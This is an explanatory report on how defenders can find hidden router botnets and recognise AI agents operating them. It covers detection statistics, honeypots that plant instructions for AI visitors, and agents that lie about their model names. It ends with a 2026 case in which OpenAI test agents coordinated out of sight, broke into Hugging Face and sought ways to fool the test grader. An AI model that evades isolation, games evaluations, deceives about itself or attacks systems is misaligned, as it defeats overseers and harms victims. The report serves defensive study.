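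Probing devices from outside takes far less effort. In 2015, Mandiant described SYNful Knock, an implant in the firmware of Cisco routers that gave an unusual reply to a certain packet. University of Michigan researchers sent that packet to every public IPv4 address and found 79 devices that replied as the implant would. One computer could test a provider's 500,000 routers within minutes. The method works only if defenders know the trigger and the implant responds to someone other than its operator. The XZ backdoor responded only to the holder of a secret key, so nobody else could have tested for it this way. Laws against unauthorised access may also limit what researchers can send to other people's devices.

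Investigators can find implants that leave no file, such as J-magic, by examining the device's memory before it restarts. On a router that runs Linux, it is useful to list the programs that read raw network traffic, since few legitimate programs need to. Copying and analysing the memory takes a specialist hours or days per device, and many devices offer no supported way to do it. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, notes that investigators may not find enough evidence on a network appliance to confirm an intrusion. Kutscher counts BRICKSTORM among the implants that run in memory. But in the organisation where CISA investigated, BRICKSTORM was also stored on disk, and a modified startup script launched it at every boot, so a simple file search could have found it too.

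Defenders have to review old logins to find an intruder who has only a stolen password. They look for activity that makes little sense, such as a firewall logging in to an office computer or an account that exists only briefly. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders created an account, used it to install the backdoor and deleted it, all within 13 minutes. The review mostly requires storage and analysts' time. It can cover only the logs that still exist, so a company that keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intrusion after 393 days can't examine the first ten months. Intruders can also delete logs, so Mandiant advises sending them to a central store immediately and setting an alert for when they stop arriving.

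Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to make this review harder too, partly because these agents might be mistaken for the ones companies use to administer their own IT systems.

Outsiders need the owner's permission for most of these steps, and owners sometimes refuse. In Guam, where Volt Typhoon had targeted organisations that serve US military bases, the power authority declined Mandiant's offer to monitor its network because of concerns about outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware.

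Defenders should reset or replace whatever they can't check. For a router, this means reinstalling the firmware from a trusted source, restoring the factory settings and changing every password and key. A provider can do much of this remotely, but if the installation fails on just 0.5% of 500,000 routers, 2,500 households lose their internet connection. Replacing every router at $60 each would cost $30 million. A reset also destroys evidence, so it has to come last. It doesn't remove a backdoor that the manufacturer installed, and an intruder can return through the same flaw if no update fixes it.

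Ordinary turnover also removes footholds, so an operator has to keep replacing them. Volt Typhoon did similar upkeep when it repeatedly copied password databases. Suppose households replace or reset 20% of their routers each year. The operator of the 50,000 compromised routers would lose 10,000 of them annually and would have to break into about 27 new ones a day to keep the network at the same size. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, as assumed earlier, the operator's agents would make about 550 attempts a day, or 14 at each provider. These attempts give defenders a steady supply of new evidence, but 14 a day are easy for a provider to miss among everyone else's probing.

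## Judging alerts and empty searches

Any test that flags compromised routers will also flag some clean ones. Clean routers outnumber compromised ones by so much that even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because the network may be absent, too small to appear in the sample, or invisible to the inspectors.

### True and false alarms

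Suppose a test catches 90% of compromised routers and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. In the running example, 50,000 of 20 million routers are compromised, a base rate of 0.25%. The test flags 45,000 compromised routers and 19,950 clean ones, so 69% of the alarms are true. If only 500 routers are compromised, the same test produces 450 true alarms and about 20,000 false ones, so one alarm in 45 is true.

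Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If C means that a router is compromised and A means that the test flags it, then

P(C | A) = P(C) × P(A | C) / [P(C) × P(A | C) + P(not C) × P(A | not C)]

The top line is the share of all routers that are both compromised and flagged, and the bottom line is the share that the test flags for any reason. People often judge an alarm by the test's accuracy alone and forget P(C), a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

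Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to a small site with a few dozen computers that log a million records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would leave 20 suspicious records in a million. A detector that catches all 20 needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of one in 1,000, only 2% are true. Missing some suspicious records reduces this share much less. If the detector catches only 70% of them, 58% of its alarms are still true at the one-in-100,000 rate.

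Axelsson was mainly concerned with the person who has to respond to the alarms. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time, although nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security. By that standard, the list with 69% true alarms is usable, but the list with one true alarm in 45 has too many false ones.

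A test sensitive enough to catch all 500 routers in the network would raise the share of true alarms only from 2.2% to 2.4%. Cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would raise it to 18%.

A second check usually helps more. If it catches 90% of the compromised routers on the list and wrongly confirms 1% of the clean ones, 405 true alarms and 200 false ones remain. At two hours per router, technicians could open all 605 in about 1,200 hours, compared with almost 41,000 hours for the original list. But the second check also misses another 45 compromised routers.

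This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If errors were independent, repeating the same test on another day would leave 405 true alarms and 20 false ones. But a household whose games console sets off a false alarm on Monday will probably set off another on Tuesday. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend using AI to sort alerts, which could make it practical to examine all 20,450. The AI is still a second check, and its own error rates have to be measured.

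### The chance of a first find

Defenders can learn that a network exists from a single foothold, so a large network gives them many chances. If each of n footholds has a probability p of being found in a given month, and the finds are independent, the probability of at least one find is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each foothold has a one in 10,000 chance of being found in a given month, the chance of finding at least one in a network of 50,000 is about 99% that month. If the chance per foothold is one in 100,000, the figure is about 39% in one month but more than 99% over a year. A network of 500 is much safer for its operator. Even at one in 10,000 per foothold, the chance of a find is only 5% in a month and 45% over a year.

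Nobody knows p for real implants. SUNBURST, the SolarWinds backdoor, allows a very rough estimate, since up to 18,000 customers installed it and FireEye found it after about nine months. That is one discovery in at most 162,000 customer-months, or a monthly p of roughly one in 160,000. At that rate, defenders would have about a 27% chance per month of finding at least one of 50,000 footholds. The estimate is probably too high for silent implants in home routers, because FireEye has professional investigators and the intruders were active in its network. The calculation also leaves out any case that nobody has discovered.

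The assumption of independence can fail badly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no existing tool can recognise the implant, and that p is otherwise two in 10,000. The average p is still one in 10,000, but the chance of finding the implant within a month falls from 99% to about 50%. Waiting another year barely raises that chance unless somebody develops a better tool.

Finding one foothold also has to lead to the others. In the ASUS campaign it did, because every compromised router had the same unusual port open. The table compares three versions of the 50,000-router network, with a monthly p of one in 10,000. It assumes that finding one router exposes every other router with the same implant design, and that the operator doesn't react.

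| Implants | Chance of a find in one month | Average number of routers exposed after a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design for all routers | 99% | 49,700 | 50,000 |
| 50 designs, 1,000 routers each | 99% | 4,800 | 35,000 |
| A different design for every router | 99% | 5 | 60 |

The chance of a first find is the same in every row, so it is a poor measure of how well defenders are doing. In the last row, five finds in a month have about a 77% chance of occurring at five different internet providers. Each provider would then see only one odd router, and a technician might reset it. A shared command server could still connect the finds, but only if the technicians keep the evidence and compare it.

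### What an empty search rules out

Suppose technicians choose 10,000 of the 20 million routers at random, inspect them perfectly and find nothing. If a share s of all routers is compromised, the probability of this result is (1 − s)^10,000. That probability is 5% when s is about 0.03%, or 6,000 routers, so this is the 95% upper limit on the number compromised. For any large random sample of n routers with no finds, the upper limit on s is close to 3/n. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

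The search practically rules out a network of 50,000 routers, which it would have about a one in 70 billion chance of missing. But it would have a 61% chance of missing a network of 1,000. To lower the limit to 500 routers, technicians would have to inspect 120,000, which would take 240,000 hours at two hours each. If a single provider inspects 1,200 of its 500,000 routers and finds them all clean, its limit is 0.25%, or 1,250 routers, which only just rules out its share of a 50,000-router network.

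A 95% limit does not mean a 95% probability that the true number is lower. Veterinarians have studied this distinction because countries want to show that their cattle are free of a disease. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, distinguish the chance that a search would detect an infection from the probability that the infection is absent when the search finds nothing. The second also depends on how likely the infection was beforehand. If a 6,000-router network and no network were equally likely before the search, an empty result lowers the probability of the network from 50% to about 5%. If intelligence reports had made the network 95% likely before the search, it would still be 49% likely afterwards.

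Real inspections also miss things. If an inspection recognises a compromised router with probability Se (its sensitivity), the chance that a search finds at least one becomes

1 − (1 − s × Se)^n

An inspection that misses half the implants is equivalent to a perfect inspection of half as many routers, so the upper limit doubles from 6,000 to 12,000. If it misses 90%, the limit rises to 60,000, and an empty search can't exclude even the 50,000-router network at the 95% level. If the inspection can't detect a particular kind of implant, Se is zero for that implant, and an empty search sets no upper limit, however many routers the technicians open.

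The calculation also requires a random sample. Suppose all 50,000 compromised routers are among four million old ones that no longer receive updates. A random sample of 10,000 would include about 2,000 old routers, of which about 25 would be compromised. If the technicians instead ask for volunteers, they may attract people who care about security and own newer equipment. If only 50 of the 10,000 routers were old, the search would find no compromised routers 53% of the time. The formula would then still give an upper limit of 6,000, about an eighth of the true number.

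Sampling only a few places causes a similar problem. If technicians inspect 2,500 routers at each of four providers, but the whole hidden network is at one of the other 36 providers, they will find nothing.

Unequal risk can also help defenders. Meletis and colleagues recommend concentrating on the groups where infection is most likely. If the technicians draw all 10,000 routers at random from the four million old ones and find nothing, the limit for that group is 1,200 infected routers. This is a fifth of the limit for all 20 million, but it does not cover the 16 million newer routers.

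An empty search also goes out of date. If a network doubles every three days, even an accurate search from early March could be of little use by the end of April.

Finding one compromised router in the 10,000 doesn't prove that the total exceeds 6,000 either. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, European guidance on disease surveillance, warns against the equivalent mistake. After one find, the best estimate would be 2,000 compromised routers, with a 95% range from about 50 to 11,000. An unrelated criminal might have compromised some of them.

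### Planted test implants

All these limits depend on Se. Defenders can measure it by planting harmless test implants on routers they own, mixing these routers into the search without telling the inspectors, and counting how many of the implants the inspectors find. Defenders can't measure Se from real cases because they don't know how many they missed.

If inspectors find 50 of 100 planted implants, their estimated sensitivity is 50%, with a 95% range of about 40% to 60%. Using the cautious figure of 40% raises the limit to 15,000 for the empty search of 10,000 routers. Small tests are easy to overrate, since inspectors who find all 20 planted implants could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%.

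CISA runs a full-scale version of such a test on US government networks. In early 2023, its specialists broke into a federal agency without warning and imitated a state-sponsored group, partly to measure how long such an intruder could stay. After five months, CISA told the agency's security staff, who had not identified the intrusion, according to SecurityWeek. One test can't establish a miss rate, but this one suggests that a lack of alarms was weak evidence that the agency's network was clean.

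Airports routinely use planted tests. Many countries require a system that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then immediately tells the screener that the threat was artificial. The results show which screeners need more training.

The planted images may also make screeners better at finding real weapons, because people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T in only a tenth of the ordinary trials. The students found more of the Ts in those trials when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that always contained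 a T and told them afterwards where it was.

In a second experiment, the students looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking suggested that the students' eyes went more readily to shapes that resembled the frequent letter, and that the students were not searching more thoroughly.

If the implants planted for a test all resemble BRICKSTORM, inspectors may get better at finding BRICKSTORM, and the measured miss rate will be too low for other implants. Detection software has a similar weakness. Axelsson describes a test of intrusion detectors, run for the US military research agency DARPA, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks the detectors had not encountered before. A separate team should therefore write several kinds of test implant, keep some of them back until the test, and report the miss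 rate for each kind. Even then, the result applies only to real implants that resemble one of the planted kinds.

The experiments with letters are more relevant to the analyst who reads 20,450 alerts, of which 450 are true, than to automatic checks, because boredom doesn't affect a program that compares file hashes.

### Lohn's model of many intelligent attackers

The calculations so far have concerned footholds that already exist. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models an earlier stage, when attackers are still trying to get through several layers of defence, such as passwords, firewalls and restricted permissions. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), wanted to know what happens when AI makes attackers both numerous and inventive.

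In the simplest version, each of k layers fails against a given attacker with probability q, and the attacker gets in only if all of them fail. The probability that at least one of M independent attackers gets in is

L = 1 − (1 − q^k)^M

With five attackers and ten weak layers that each fail 43% of the time, L is about 0.1%. Seventeen more layers of the same quality would keep L at about 0.1% against five million attackers. The number of attackers has to grow exponentially with the number of layers to keep L from falling.

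Lohn then lets the attackers learn. Each attempt now breaks the current layer with probability q, and a broken layer stays broken for that attacker. On average, an attacker fails (1 − q)/q times at each layer. Every failure is also a chance for the defender to notice, with probability d. A discovered attacker is expelled, and the defender repairs everything that attacker broke. Lohn's formula for at least one undetected success is

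L = 1 − [1 − (1 − d)^(k(1 − q)/q)]^M

Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers, with q and d both at 5%. An attacker fails 285 times on average, and L is just under 5%. If d doubles to 10%, L falls to about one in 100 million. Doubling the number of attackers only about doubles L. Mittelsteadt and colleagues rely on this result when they argue that even modest improvements in detection are worth a lot.

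The same steepness can hurt defenders when d falls. If d drops from 5% to 2.5%, the formula gives about 73 successful attackers out of 100,000, so a breach is practically certain. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to stay below the thresholds that trigger alarms, which would lower d. The model therefore supports investment in detection, but it does not show that defenders will have the advantage.

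The formula is also too optimistic because it gives every attacker the average number of failures. Some attackers are lucky and get through with far fewer, and they are the ones most likely to remain undetected. Allowing for luck, an attacker passes one layer unnoticed with probability

q / [q + d(1 − q)]

which is 51% in Lohn's example. About 45 attackers in a million would pass all 15 layers. Among 100,000 attackers, that makes an average of four or five successes, and the chance of at least one is 99% instead of less than 5%. Lohn's main conclusion survives this correction, though the numbers are less comforting. Doubling d now lowers the risk to about 1%, and 22 layers instead of 15 would bring it below 5% without better detection. Each doubling of the number of attackers still requires only about one more layer.

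Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. That is doubtful for agents building a latent network. Agents under common direction have good reason to share, since a method that works on one router will usually work on others of the same model. Lohn's analysis also leaves out a benefit for defenders, since a password change prompted by one attacker stops every other attacker who had that password.

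The layers may not be independent either. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), an earlier version of the theory, adds a factor for defences that tend to fail together. If each further layer is 1.5 times as likely to fail once the earlier ones have failed, the risk in the example with five attackers and ten layers rises from 0.1% to about 4%. Similar attackers, however, help the defender, because a defence that stops one will probably stop the rest. Agents that run on the same model may be similar, so 100,000 of them could amount to far fewer independent attackers.

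A patient intruder can avoid most of the failed attempts that detection depends on. Volt Typhoon logged in with passwords stolen from administrators, which got it through several layers at once and looked like ordinary work. Home routers have few layers, and with a single layer and the same 5% values, about half of attackers would get in unnoticed.

In December 2025 Lohn gave a darker assessment in an op-ed for *The National Interest*. According to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), Lohn warned that layered defence may break down against adaptive attackers at large scale. That warning is compatible with the model, in which layers work only if there are many of them and they are reasonably independent and well monitored.

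The largest gap for a latent network is what happens after the break-in. Lohn's 2019 version assumes that every broken defence gives defenders a continuing chance to discover the intruder, which Lohn notes is true of some defences but not others. If an intruder breaks one defence a day and defenders take ten days to find and repair each one, the number of broken defences levels off at ten. The assumption is a poor fit for a silent implant on a home router that nobody inspects, which could go undiscovered for years. At one new router a day and an average of three years to discovery, the total would level off only at about 1,100.

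## Recognising AI agents as the operators

Defenders may establish that a few hundred compromised routers form one network without learning what operates it. The operator could be a person typing commands, a fixed script or an AI agent, and the best response depends on which it is. Police can look for a person, and one patch or signature may stop a fixed script everywhere. An agent may search for another way in as soon as defenders close the first one, but if it uses a company's model, that company can read its instructions and block its access.

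In their May 2026 report, Mittelsteadt and colleagues name three difficulties. Agents vary their behaviour, so they may never form the habits that analysts use to recognise a familiar group of hackers. They can also spread their work over several models and companies, leaving each company with only part of the record. The report cites an experiment in which two models writing malicious code together succeeded in 43% of cases, compared with 3% when models worked alone. Finally, agents can attack many targets at once. Security teams now save careful investigation for the few sophisticated attacks, an approach that won't work if most attacks are sophisticated.

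Attacking many targets mainly gives defenders more work. It could even make AI agents easier to recognise, because a campaign against hundreds of organisations leaves hundreds of samples that defenders can compare if the victims share them.

### What a model provider can see

Model providers have the best view of agents that use their services. In GTG-1002, the 2025 campaign against about 30 organisations, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did 80% to 90% of the work and kept track of each target separately. Anthropic could estimate that share because its records contained the hackers' messages and the model's actions, while each victim had evidence only of its own break-in.

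Even with such records, a provider has to examine whole campaigns. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that each request in a campaign can look reasonable on its own. The provider can recognise the campaign from the sequence of requests, as the agent covers more of the target, confirms particular weaknesses, gets deeper access and extracts more data.

The provider is most likely to raise a false alarm over a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems. The tester's requests follow much the same sequence as an attacker's, and the provider can't see the contract that authorises the work. A request to break into 50,000 home routers should be easier to judge, since no tester has permission from that many households. But an agent may work out a break-in method on a single router that the operator owns and leave the rest to a script, in which case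 the provider would see only what looks like research on one router.

Provider logs don't help if the operator runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Operators who do this lose less capability than they used to. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that in April 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.1 outscored Claude 4.6 on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability analysis. Some attackers have already switched to open models because of Claude's safeguards, so a fall in cases reported by providers could just mean that more attackers have switched.

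Some use of open-weight models is still visible to a hosting company. ToxNetV2's controller, for example, reached GLM-5.2 through Nvidia's hosting service, and a host like that could search requests for misuse much as Anthropic does.

### Malware that calls a model

Some malware contacts a language model while it runs. In June 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented LAMEHUG, which Russian state-sponsored hackers used against Ukrainian targets. LAMEHUG requested commands from a language model during the attack instead of having them built in. Another piece of malware, PROMPTFLUX, was meant to have Gemini rewrite its code every hour, which would have required 24 requests a day.

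*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) suggests detecting AI agents on office computers with a rule that raises an alarm when a program looks up the address of a model service and then opens a command line. Windows computers can log both events with Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool, so the rule can catch a program that runs for only a few seconds. The rule can't detect agents inside virtual machines or agents that run entirely in the cloud.

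Coding assistants do the same thing all day. A company can exempt the assistants it has approved, but employees also install others without asking, and most of these are harmless. The rule is most useful on machines where nobody writes software, such as a reception desk computer or a payroll server.

Home routers can't run Sysmon, but an internet provider that logs DNS lookups might notice a household contacting a model service every hour, day and night. It couldn't tell whether the router, a phone or a smart speaker was responsible. The company that runs the model has a better chance of spotting the network. If all 50,000 routers in the running example sent one request an hour, the company would receive 1.2 million a day, and it could check whether thousands of households were using the same few accounts. It could still miss an idle network, which may send no requests.

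### Fingerprints in traffic and writing

Encryption hides the content of an agent's traffic but not its size or timing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used these two features to train a classifier on encrypted traffic between users and 50 agents. The classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 would mean no missed cases or false alarms. However, in both this study and *ANT* (2026), a newer collection of 276,417 traffic flows for testing such methods, the observer sits between the user and the agent's service, and a hospital under attack is not on that path.

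*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies detection from the side of the website that an agent visits. The researchers built a site with small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse is over a panel, and sent six web agents, three conventional crawlers and 30 people to it. The site recorded the timing of requests, technical details of each connection, and mouse and keyboard activity. Using all this data, a classifier told the six agents and the people apart without error. The crawlers, which don't use a mouse, could be identified from their connections alone.

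That perfect score is weaker evidence for router break-ins than it seems, because it depends on mouse and keyboard data, which an intruder at a command line doesn't produce. Timing alone gave 86% accuracy, and connection details gave 77% to 82%. The combined F1 score was just above 0.6 after three requests, and GreyNoise's sensors received only 30 requests in three months from the ASUS campaign. All 30 people in the test also used a laptop belonging to the researchers, so the classifier may have learned some of that laptop's characteristics as signs of a human connection. With only 30 people, the true rate of mistaking a person for an agent could be as high as about 10%.

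Traffic patterns can reveal what kind of task an agent is doing, but less reliably than they do for microservices, the small programs that make up many large websites. *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity* (2026) tested this with nine kinds of task. The score was 0.66 for agents and 0.92 for microservices, while guessing would score 0.11.

Other researchers have tried to identify agents from what they write. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to shared software) from five coding agents. A classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 0.97, although it recognised only 57% of the requests from Claude Code, the rarest agent in the data. The test included no human authors. A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human and separated AI from human work with a score of 0.89. The labels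 were unreliable, however, because at least 5% of the "human" requests openly mentioned help from an agent.

Nearly all of the signal that distinguished one agent from another was in the descriptions and messages that accompany the code, rather than the code itself. This makes agents harder to identify from an implant, which normally arrives without a description. A human hacker may also have asked an assistant to write the implant, so AI-written code on a router is weak evidence that an agent operates the network.

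Legitimate agents are likely to be the most common false positive for all of these fingerprints. An agent that compares flight prices and one that tries stolen passwords may use the same model and browser software, and a classifier trained to recognise that software would flag both. As more people use agents for shopping and paperwork, harmless visitors will account for a growing majority of correct "agent" labels.

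Recognising an attack tool has a similar limit. ARTEX is an AI agent for penetration testing that a Chinese developer published in July 2026. Its operator supplies a target and an aim, one agent plans each step, and others carry it out. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) summarises research by the security company Wiz, which found that the agent began the same way at every victim investigated, downloading the target's scripts, configuration files and technical documentation within minutes of first contact. This is some evidence against the expectation that agents will have no stable habits, at least while many attackers use the same tool.

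By October, when the developer withdrew ARTEX's source code, people had copied it more than 12,000 times. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six hacking groups that have abused the tool, and honest testers can use it too. Its behaviour therefore identifies the tool but not who is using it.

### Decoys that test their visitors

A decoy can help identify whether an intruder is a person, a script or an agent by presenting prompts that each would respond to differently. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes the first well-known attempt, in which the research group Palisade hid instructions in the text displayed by an ordinary remote-login decoy. A script doesn't understand the instructions and a person is unlikely to follow them, but an agent may run the requested command. The decoy then measures how quickly the visitor responds, since agents type faster than people.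 Palisade counts visitors that follow the instructions as potential agents, and those that also respond at machine speed as confirmed agents.

The project's results come from the early post *Hunting for AI hackers*, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues.

| Date | Attempts to connect | Potential agents | Confirmed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three months | 7.6 million | 7 | 1 |
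| December 2025 | 16.6 million | 14 | 3 |
| Early 2026 | More than 21 million | 14 | 3 |

The count of 14 potential agents refers to 14 attempts from seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 agents. The more than four million attempts after the December count added no potential agents.

Palisade concluded from its first results that agents existed but were rare in mass hacking. That was probably right at the time, but later figures are harder to interpret because the test has become less sensitive. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden instructions were generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5. An agent that notices the instructions also learns that it is in a decoy. A flat count could therefore mean that agents remained rare or that they stopped following the hidden instructions.

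The decoy also covers only remote logins to a single server. In autumn 2026, a Chinese state-aligned group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 used ARTEX in an attack on the IT software company ConnectWise and its customers. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the attack reached more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. The decoy would have recorded none of this. The rate rules out a person at a keyboard, but it doesn't prove that agents were at work, because simple scripts have guessed passwords at such speeds for decades.

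Pasquini and colleagues question the intruder directly instead of using hidden instructions. Their decoys offer something an intruder wants, such as login keys, but first require the visitor to name the AI model it uses and briefly justify each request in writing. Many agents answer truthfully, while others give false names, usually those of retired models. One agent running on Grok-4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 41 different names, not counting variant spellings, and gave its true name only once. The first plausible name, excluding placeholders and retired models, was correct in 89% of runs.

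If the name doesn't help, the written justifications may still identify the model, because models differ in wording and the details they include. Using both, the system picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became much less useful, but the justifications still helped.

The decoys can also identify the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Some harnesses mask passwords before the model reads them. If a decoy hands out a fake password and gets back a masked version, this narrows down the possible harnesses. A decoy can also leave a request unanswered and time how long the visitor waits. Such tests correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

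These percentages measure how well the decoys distinguish one agent from another, not how often they would misidentify a person as an agent. If a person had a chatbot fill in the paperwork, the text would read just like the chatbot's. Trace, an earlier system that Pasquini and colleagues describe, needs no paperwork because it works from the commands a visitor types. It identified the correct model family in 98% of sessions, but the test covered only seven models in a single scenario.

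Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false positives from decoys, because a decoy has no legitimate users. That is a good reason to treat every visitor as unexpected, but not necessarily as hostile. Research scanners contact every public address, and harmless agents can reach a decoy by chance. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers searching for odd names and repeated phrases found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a school chemistry wiki, though much of this is unconfirmed.

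A more basic problem in the case of the 50,000 routers is that the agents may never attack a decoy themselves. Suppose agents make 200 attempts on each of 50 router models until they have a reliable method, which a script then applies. The agents account for 10,000 of the million attempts, or 1%. The other 99% come from a script that can't read instructions or write justifications, so most decoys would record an agent-built network as an ordinary one.

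Decoys should work better where the agent has to make its own decisions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest placing them near things a self-sustaining agent would need, such as GPU clusters, cloud passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

### Labels for honest agents

Honest operators could make the search easier by labelling their agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that banks, hospitals and other critical organisations require an agent identifier, a signed digital credential that names the agent, the organisation responsible for it and the actions it may take. A registry would confirm that the credential is genuine and still valid.

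In one hypothetical example, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer and then starts asking for the patient's old insurance records. The insurer sees that the agent is exceeding its permissions, blocks it and phones the hospital, which discovers that somebody has hijacked the agent.

Attackers who run their own models won't register them, so identifiers help mostly by ruling out harmless agents. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 visits from agents a day, of which 100 are hostile. If 90% of the 9,900 harmless visits carry identifiers, the bank has 1,090 unlabelled visits to examine, and 9% of those are hostile, compared with 1% of all agent visits.

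The false positives are the 990 harmless agents whose operators haven't registered them, so a missing identifier justifies a closer look but not an automatic block. Attackers can also steal credentials or hijack a registered agent, so a valid identifier doesn't prove good behaviour. Agents that work through an ordinary web browser may have no good way to present an identifier, and dozens of incompatible standards are competing.

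Identifiers might help when the agents rent servers or open accounts, but only if hosting companies ask for them. They would not expose the later break-ins in the running example, because nobody checks identifiers at a home router.

### When to call an operation autonomous

"Autonomous" can mean that an agent chose and carried out the steps of an attack, or that no person was directing it. Both differ from an AI model helping a human hacker. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates assisting an attack from executing one, and says that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out long attacks alone. That finding is no longer a safe reason to rule out autonomous attacks, because in April 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could each complete a simulated 32-step intrusion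 without human help, although the test networks were small and weakly defended.

One captured request to a model, as with LAMEHUG, is enough to show that AI assisted an operation. To show that an agent carried it out, investigators need a sequence of steps in which each step responds sensibly to the result of the last. The steps must also come too quickly for a person and adapt more flexibly than a script could. A victim's logs can sometimes contain such a sequence.

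Showing that nobody directed the agent is much harder, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues call it an unsolved challenge. They suggest that pauses at decision points may indicate a person reviewing the agent's work. But slow tools and limits on model requests also cause pauses, and a person may have chosen the target beforehand even if the attack has no pauses. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that Storm-0940's agents sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, yet Microsoft attributes the campaign to a state-aligned group.

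The share of work that agents do is also a poor guide. Session logs that investigators obtained show that the operator of the dental clinic's botnet wrote only 11% of the text but chose all the victims. The security company Palo Alto Networks likewise identified one attacker's model and harness from files that the attacker had accidentally exposed. Without such records, or a provider's, an investigator can usually say only that an agent probably carried out the steps, not what its instructions were.

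Indirect tests can't easily make up for missing records. Suppose one intrusion in 100 has no human director, and a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. After one positive result, the chance that an intrusion has no human director is 8%. After two independent positive results it is 45%, and after three it is 88%. Real tests are rarely independent, because a single fast, fluent agent working for a criminal could be wrongly flagged by all three.

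Investigators should keep looking for a person until they have the operator's instructions or the model's logs. If they wrongly decide that nobody is in charge, the police may stop searching for someone who can build another network. Defenders can prepare to clean the compromised routers in the meantime, provided they plan for an operator that adapts.

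## How hidden coordination among agents was found in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It is the largest known case of unauthorised coordination among AI agents, and investigators obtained the models' logs, which is rare. In September, outside researchers without access to the models' logs found messages from other OpenAI agents on a German wiki, then linked an attack on a software library to the company as well. In all three cases somebody noticed the activity early, but working out what it was took weeks or months.

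### A message board inside OpenAI

The agents in the July incident were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. But they all installed software from the same internal server and found they could leave notes for one another there. The first known note dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether any other agent could upload a file it needed.

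In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) focus on 7 to 13 July. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and read the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, largely with the help of AI agents they describe as often unreliable. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

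The agents were trying to get better test scores. According to OpenAI's technical report, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got them, which OpenAI's version did not do. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool the program.

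### Fifty-five days of signals

OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts together give this sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Who saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | A team inside OpenAI | Leaders of the later security response did not learn of the board |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network | OpenAI's monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Staff traced the scan to the test and let it continue |
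| 4–5 July | The software server crashed under the agents' traffic | OpenAI's monitoring, then incident responders | Responders found an unauthorised account, closed the known flaws and rebuilt the server |
| By 16 July | Several related alerts about a break-in | Hugging Face | The company removed the intruder and disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI's monitoring tool | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
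| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI's responders | They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them |

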